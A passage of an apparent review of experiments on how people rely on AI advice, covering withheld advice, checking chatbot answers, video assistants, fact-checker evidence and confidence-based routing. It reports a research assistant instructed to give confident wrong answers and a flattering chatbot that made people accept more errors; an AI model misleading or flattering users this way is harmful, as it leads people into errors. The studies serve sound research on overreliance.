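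Among experts, withholding some advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted it. The comparison includes only decisions where an expert's first choice was poor, so that accepting advice would have helped. Before any advice had been withheld, experts in the two groups accepted it at similar rates, 61% in the withholding group and 57% in the other. Afterwards, the rates were 67% and 41%. Those who had received advice every time apparently grew tired of it, even though it was always sound.

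### Less advice, less effort

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call cognitive burden, the effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own judgment. An expert already has an opinion and must reconcile each recommendation with it, so it is a relief when the assistant occasionally withholds advice. For someone who finds the decision itself hard, advice saves effort, so withholding it brings no such relief.

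A short questionnaire at the end of the study asked whether understanding the AI was demanding and whether it was hard to judge when to rely on it. Experts who sometimes received no advice reported an average burden of 2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for experts who always received it. Non-experts averaged 2.81 in both groups. The difference between experts and non-experts was statistically significant (p = .024). People who reported a lower burden also accepted more advice.

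This supports the explanation but leaves most of the effect unexplained. The researchers estimate that the lower burden raised experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points, out of a total rise of about 15. They still write that burden accounts for the effect, partly because withholding has almost no direct effect once burden is included in the analysis. But that estimate of the direct effect combines experts and non-experts. Acceptance rose by 15.1 points among the 115 experts and fell by 5.3 points among the 340 non-experts. These changes average out to almost exactly zero, so the combined estimate would be close to zero whatever the explanation.

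Participants also completed the questionnaire after making their decisions. Someone who had just gone along with the assistant twice may have remembered it as easy to deal with and so reported a lower burden. Wolczynski and colleagues acknowledge that this timing prevents a firm conclusion.

Irritation is another possible explanation, since confident people might well stop listening to an assistant that keeps proposing pointless changes. The assistant had twice told people who always got advice to change their choice, however good it was, while the other group saw "No advice available" instead. As a result, it disagreed with the first group about three times in the first six tasks and with the second group about once.

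The researchers tested this by checking whether experts who had faced more disagreement accepted less advice later, and found that they did not. But everyone who always got advice received the same two needless recommendations. Any further disagreement came from their own poor choices, and people who choose poorly have more reason to take advice. The check therefore can't measure the effect of the needless recommendations. A fairer comparison would be with an assistant that always gave advice and approved every good choice.

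### Instructions and random withholding

The two groups also read different instructions. One read that the assistant would advise on every decision. The other read that it would advise only when this was "highly valuable to you", and that any recommendation reflected "high-confidence, high-value input". The second description was untrue, because the computer picked at random which advice to withhold.

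Wolczynski and colleagues defend both choices. They study the explanation and the silence together because people who use such a system in practice will usually have been told something about why it is sometimes silent. They withhold advice at random so that the results don't depend on one particular rule for when to hold back. Both points are fair, but the experiment can't separate the effect of silence from the effect of being told that the remaining advice is especially good.

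Acceptance rates were similar before the assistant first withheld advice, which is some evidence that the instructions alone did little. But that comparison involves few decisions, and its margin of error is wide enough that the instructions could have more than tripled the odds of acceptance or cut them by more than half. Better evidence is that experts who had sometimes received no advice were not clearly more confident in the recommendations they did get (p = .49).

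Because the advice was always good, withholding it also directly harmed people's decisions. On tasks 3 to 6, the two groups made good first choices equally often, but 91% of final choices were good in the group that always got advice, compared with 83% in the group whose assistant sometimes withheld it.

| Good final choices on tasks 3 to 8 (%) | Advice on every task | Advice sometimes withheld |
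|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 83 | 84 |
| Everyone else | 92 | 84 |

Experts accepted advice more readily at the end, which roughly made up for the advice they had missed. Non-experts did worse. These results don't count against AI abstention in general, because a real assistant would try to withhold its worst advice, and this one had no bad advice to withhold. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether seeing an assistant withhold advice makes people better at rejecting its errors. Experts who became more receptive to an assistant like the one in the film experiments would have done worse as a result.

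### Whether people decline when the assistant does

Participants always had to choose one of the options. When they saw "No advice available", their first choice was already filled in on the screen, so confirming it was easiest. The experiment therefore can't show whether an assistant's "I don't know" leads people to say it too, though it does show that withholding advice can change how they receive later advice.

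Confidence ratings are the closest evidence, though indirect, and they suggest no change. On the last two tasks, people rated their confidence in their first choice at 52 out of 100 if the assistant had sometimes withheld advice and 53 if it had always given advice. Seeing the assistant withhold advice doesn't seem to have made people doubt themselves more on later questions. But the ratings don't show how its silence affected their confidence on the question where it happened, because people gave their ratings before the message appeared.

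The wording matters here as well. Participants had read that the assistant speaks only when its advice is valuable, so they could take its silence to mean that they were doing fine without help, which might make them more willing to answer. Hearing "I don't know" might make them less willing, because it suggests that the question is hard, though both responses count as AI abstention. Wolczynski and colleagues likewise expect that people would respond differently to an assistant that gave uncertainty as its reason, or gave no reason.

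The paper's review of earlier research describes a small literature on how people react when an assistant gives no answer. These studies deal mainly with refusals on safety grounds, which tend to frustrate people, and with expressions of doubt. The review mentions no test of whether people also decline to answer after the assistant does.

Such a test would need a penalty for errors, a way to decline and three groups answering the same questions. The first group would have an assistant that always answers, the second would have one that says "I don't know" whenever the first assistant is wrong, and the third would have none. If the second group declined about as often as the third on the questions where its assistant said "I don't know", the assistant would only have left people to their own judgment. A much higher rate would mean that people took the assistant's "I don't know" as a reason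 to doubt their own answers. The rate could also be lower, if people who have an assistant feel that they ought to give an answer.

The experiment should also record what people do when the second assistant gives a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.2 withholds or only partly answers 9% of the questions in the Artificial Analysis test, and about 13% of the answers it does give are wrong. Someone who has seen the assistant withhold an answer may conclude that the answers it does give are reliable, and copy them more readily than before. Wolczynski and colleagues found no such increase in people's confidence in the advice, but their assistant never gave a wrong answer.

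## Checking an AI answer against search results and evidence

Someone who doubts an assistant's answer can check it instead of copying it or saying "I don't know". In the 2024 medical experiment, people could search the web and still adopted many of the assistant's errors. Later experiments recorded what people looked at, or varied the sources they could use to check. Nearly all of them required people to answer every question, so the results show how well checking works but not what people do when they are still unsure after checking.

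### Who checks a chatbot's answer

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognize themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, though many sources say Asian elephants. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered three of each person's questions correctly and three incorrectly, at random. Some people got a neutral chatbot, and others got a warm one that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the subject further.

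A button beside each question opened a Google search for it, and people could use any other source, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They could earn ten pence per question and lost nothing for errors. The four answer options did not include "I don't know". The right answer to one question was "None", because no investment firm had made the commitment described in the question, but choosing "None" makes a factual claim rather than declining to answer.

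People visited at least one outside page on about 62% of the questions, though 82 people opened an ordinary web page (one that wasn't an AI tool) for all six questions and 63 never opened one. Only 1% of the ordinary pages they visited came from links in the chatbot's answers. People probably check less in everyday life. Here they had a search button beside every question and knew that an extension was recording them, and many others had quit when asked to install it.

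Despite this checking, people accepted many wrong answers. The published regression estimates imply that a person who was average on everything the researchers measured would accept roughly 35% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and 53% of the warm one's. The same person would answer about 75% of the questions correctly when the neutral chatbot was right and 15% when it was wrong. The margins of error are wide, but the figures suggest that people who rejected a wrong answer often chose another wrong one.

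Everyone had the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have made without it. They might have made many, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the most common misleading answer in search results. This may also be why people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues think people settled for any page that agreed with the chatbot, but even a careful search could have turned up the same mistake.

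People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using such tools to check answers. However, the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual. People who consult a second chatbot may already be better at questions like these.

Whether people checked an answer depended much more on their trust in chatbots than on the answer itself. They were as likely to open an ordinary web page after a right answer as after a wrong one, and slightly more likely if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. For each additional standard deviation of trust (a little over one point on a seven-point scale), the odds of opening an ordinary page were more than 90% lower. People who trusted chatbots more were also more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

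Yazan and colleagues call this prior trust, but they measured it after the task, as in the puzzle experiments, so catching the chatbot's errors may have lowered it. People checked right and wrong answers equally often, which is unsurprising, since anyone who could tell them apart in advance would have little need to check.

The chatbot's warmth had no clear effect on how often people checked its answers, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would accept a wrong one (p = .030). Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect appeared when the chatbot was wrong, though the estimate for right answers was nearly as large (p = .057). Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, which would explain why it had no clear effect on their accuracy.

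### Videos that take time to check

Checking a video usually takes longer than checking a web page. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) had 917 people answer nine questions each about videos on the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. People answered three questions in each of three rounds, and each round included three videos that contained the answers. The videos were under a minute long for some people and one to four minutes long for others.

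One group had only the videos. A second also had an assistant, based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that could process the videos. A third had the same assistant for two rounds, but in the last round the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers without any sign of doubt. Participants had to type an answer to every question before continuing, and "don't know" would have counted as wrong.

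The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the longer videos, depending on whether people had watched the part with the answer. Several figures are calculated from published differences.

| Assistant | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 50 |
| Helpful | 93 | 85 |
| Giving wrong answers | 81 | 17 |

Average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 with each type of assistant, and only slightly lower among people who hadn't watched the relevant part. People who relied on the misleading assistant without watching that part were right about one time in six, but felt about as sure as everyone else.

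People chose whether to watch, so the two columns may contain different kinds of people. Combining the columns avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. In the last round, people with the longer videos got roughly 75% of the questions right with no assistant and a little over 40% with the misleading one.

Until that round, people who relied on the helpful assistant without watching the videos were about as accurate as people who watched without an assistant (85% against 86%), and they finished sooner. Many learned to skip the videos. With the longer videos and the helpful assistant, the share of questions on which people only asked the assistant rose from 37% in the first round to 59% in the third.

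Some people noticed that something was wrong. According to the published counts, in the last round, people who had asked the assistant first went on to watch the relevant part of the video about 15% of the time when the assistant was helpful, for short and long videos alike. When it was misleading, they did so 27% of the time for short videos and 20% for long ones. This fits the idea that people check less when checking takes longer, though the difference between 27% and 20% could be chance.

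### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can make checking quicker by gathering the evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI's work people should see. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, showed different parts of the fact-checker's work to nine groups of raters, while a tenth group worked without it. The groups averaged 72 people.

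All the raters could do their own research online, and they could decline to answer by pressing "skip" or choosing "Can't confidently assess". But the researchers asked them to avoid declining and scored "Can't confidently assess" as wrong. The researchers do not report how often raters declined.

The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, and its verdict was right on 60.5% of them. In the table, figures marked "about" are converted from published regression coefficients.

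| What raters saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right (%) | Correct when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71 | 62 |
| Search results and evidence | 79 | 64 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86 | about 43 |
| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84 | about 46 |

Search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy by eight points on sentences where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, the gain grew to 15 points where the verdict was right, but accuracy fell by about 19 points where it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Overall, raters were right 67.3% of the time without assistance, 69.8% with evidence, reasoning and verdict, and 73.3% with evidence alone. Only evidence alone produced a statistically clear improvement (p = .023).

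When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw only the verdict and the AI's confidence were right about 53% of the time, which also shows clear overreliance. Jain and colleagues found no significant harm from showing the verdict alone, but the estimate was still negative and the test could easily have missed a real effect, so it may still be harmful. These results occurred even though the fact-checker's box carried a warning that its contents could be misleading.

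Hiding the verdict is better only when the verdict is often wrong. If raters reacted the same way to a more reliable fact-checker, showing them everything except its confidence would beat showing only the evidence once the verdict was right more than about 76% of the time. The fact-checker's verdict was right for 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences in the test set.

The form of the evidence also mattered. Raw search results without selected quotations took raters the longest to work through and didn't improve their accuracy. In another version, raters saw two complete outputs, one making the case that the sentence was accurate and one the case that it wasn't. This avoided overreliance but didn't help either, perhaps because there was so much text that raters ignored it.

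Paying for accuracy didn't help people resist the AI's wrong verdicts. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On sentences where the AI was wrong, raters offered this bonus were right 67% of the time without assistance and about 40% of the time with the AI's reasoning and verdict. This resembles the puzzle experiments, in which people who tried harder had more right answers to lose.

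In Jain and colleagues' experiments, some raters never saw the AI's verdict. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, showed everyone the AI's answer and varied only the material they could check it against. Participants saw details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about conservation and had to mark each one correct or incorrect. About 30% of the details were wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had the three most relevant passages, and some had an AI's explanation of the answer.

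People judged answers faster with either passages or explanations. With passages, they were about as accurate as with the full article, but with explanations they accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. The researchers had asked the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so explanations might work better if the AI were asked to look for mistakes.

### Routing uncertain questions to people

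Jain and colleagues chose the 280 uncertain sentences for a method called confidence-based routing, in which the AI handles what it is sure of and people handle the rest. It worked as follows:

1. The fact-checker produced up to 50 separate judgments of each sentence.
2. The majority judgment became its verdict, and the share of judgments that agreed became its confidence. If 36 out of 40 agreed, its confidence was 90%.
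3. If its confidence was above 62%, the verdict stood.
4. Otherwise, several people judged the sentence, and their majority decided.

This is a form of AI abstention in which someone else takes over the question. The gain in overall accuracy equals the share of questions passed to people multiplied by how much more accurate people are than the AI on those questions. People received 280 of the 1,918 sentences (14.6%). Their majority answer was right on 71.3% of these and the AI's on 60.5%, a difference of 10.8 points. Overall accuracy should therefore rise by about 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8), and it did, from 87.7% to 89.3%. People alone reached 80.6% over the whole set, so the combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

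When people also saw search results and evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, but many of these raters had taken part before. In a later round with practiced raters, routing reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence, so much of the earlier gain may have come from practice. Showing the practiced raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74% to 70%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported results, which tends to overstate the method's accuracy.

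### When neither the AI nor the person knows

Routing helped much less in a follow-up on harder and more varied questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with 420 people on questions ranging from graduate-level science to judging whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. Participants could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely only on AI. They gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, and the researchers describe no option to decline.

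On the 952 test questions, the AI was right on 68.9% and the majority answer from people was right on 49.9%. The best method for routing questions between them reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Perfect routing could have reached about 78%, because the majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions.

The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On questions about suspicious behavior, it separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Good routing might have helped most on these questions, because the AI and the people were more evenly matched there than on most others. Adjusting the confidence scores to match the AI's average accuracy can't fix this, because routing also requires scores that tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

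Xu and colleagues looked more closely at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI got 46 of them (37.7%) right, while people working without its suggestions got 28.4% right. Passing all these questions to them would therefore have lowered accuracy.

Another group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from the 46 questions that the AI got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points (p = .006). On the 76 that the AI got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = .21). The second answer could have helped on those questions, but people tended to fix on the first and discount the second even when it was right.

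Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. The figures only weakly support that interpretation, because on questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions did no worse than people who didn't. The figures do show that the suggestions mainly passed on the AI's correct answers and did little to help people catch its errors.

In a third approach, the AI split each question into parts and asked people only about the parts it was unsure of. This failed completely on the questions about whether an assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, because the AI split up the conversation's topic, such as gardening, and never asked about the assistant's behavior.

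The subset included 11 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and neither the AI nor the majority of unassisted people got any of them right. If a right answer gained one point and a wrong one lost one point, the AI would score −30 on all 122 questions, and people who saw its top two answers would score about −29. Leaving every question blank would score zero, so when the AI is unsure and the person doesn't know either, the question should go to an expert or stay unanswered.

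### What makes checking work

As with searching the internet, whether checking is worth the effort depends on how much a person trusts the answer she already has. Suppose a right answer earns ten cents, a wrong one loses ten cents, and declining earns nothing. Checking would give her the right answer 80% of the time. If she thinks the assistant is right 75% of the time, copying its answer is worth five cents on average and checking is worth six, less the effort, so she should check only if she values the effort at less than one cent. If she thinks it is right only 40% of the time, copying loses two cents on average, so she should check unless she values the effort at more than six cents, in which case she should decline. In experiments that require an answer, people who would otherwise decline have to copy or guess.

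Selected quotations and short passages make an answer easier to check. An AI's explanation does too, but it also gives people reasons to accept the answer. Seeing the evidence before the verdict might prevent this, though none of these experiments tested the order directly. The best version in Jain and colleagues' experiments left out the verdict, and in their example of the full version, the verdict appears above the evidence. Raters who read the quotations and made a judgment before seeing the verdict might get most of the benefit of both.

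Making people decide before they see an AI's advice may also help. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that this can reduce overreliance. But it is not enough by itself. In the 2024 experiment with law school entrance questions, people answered first and still often switched to wrong advice, though most of their first answers were also wrong. A first view probably protects people better when it rests on evidence, as it does for someone who has watched the video. A person whose first response is "I don't know" has no answer to compare with the assistant's, so she depends even more on evidence she can judge herself.
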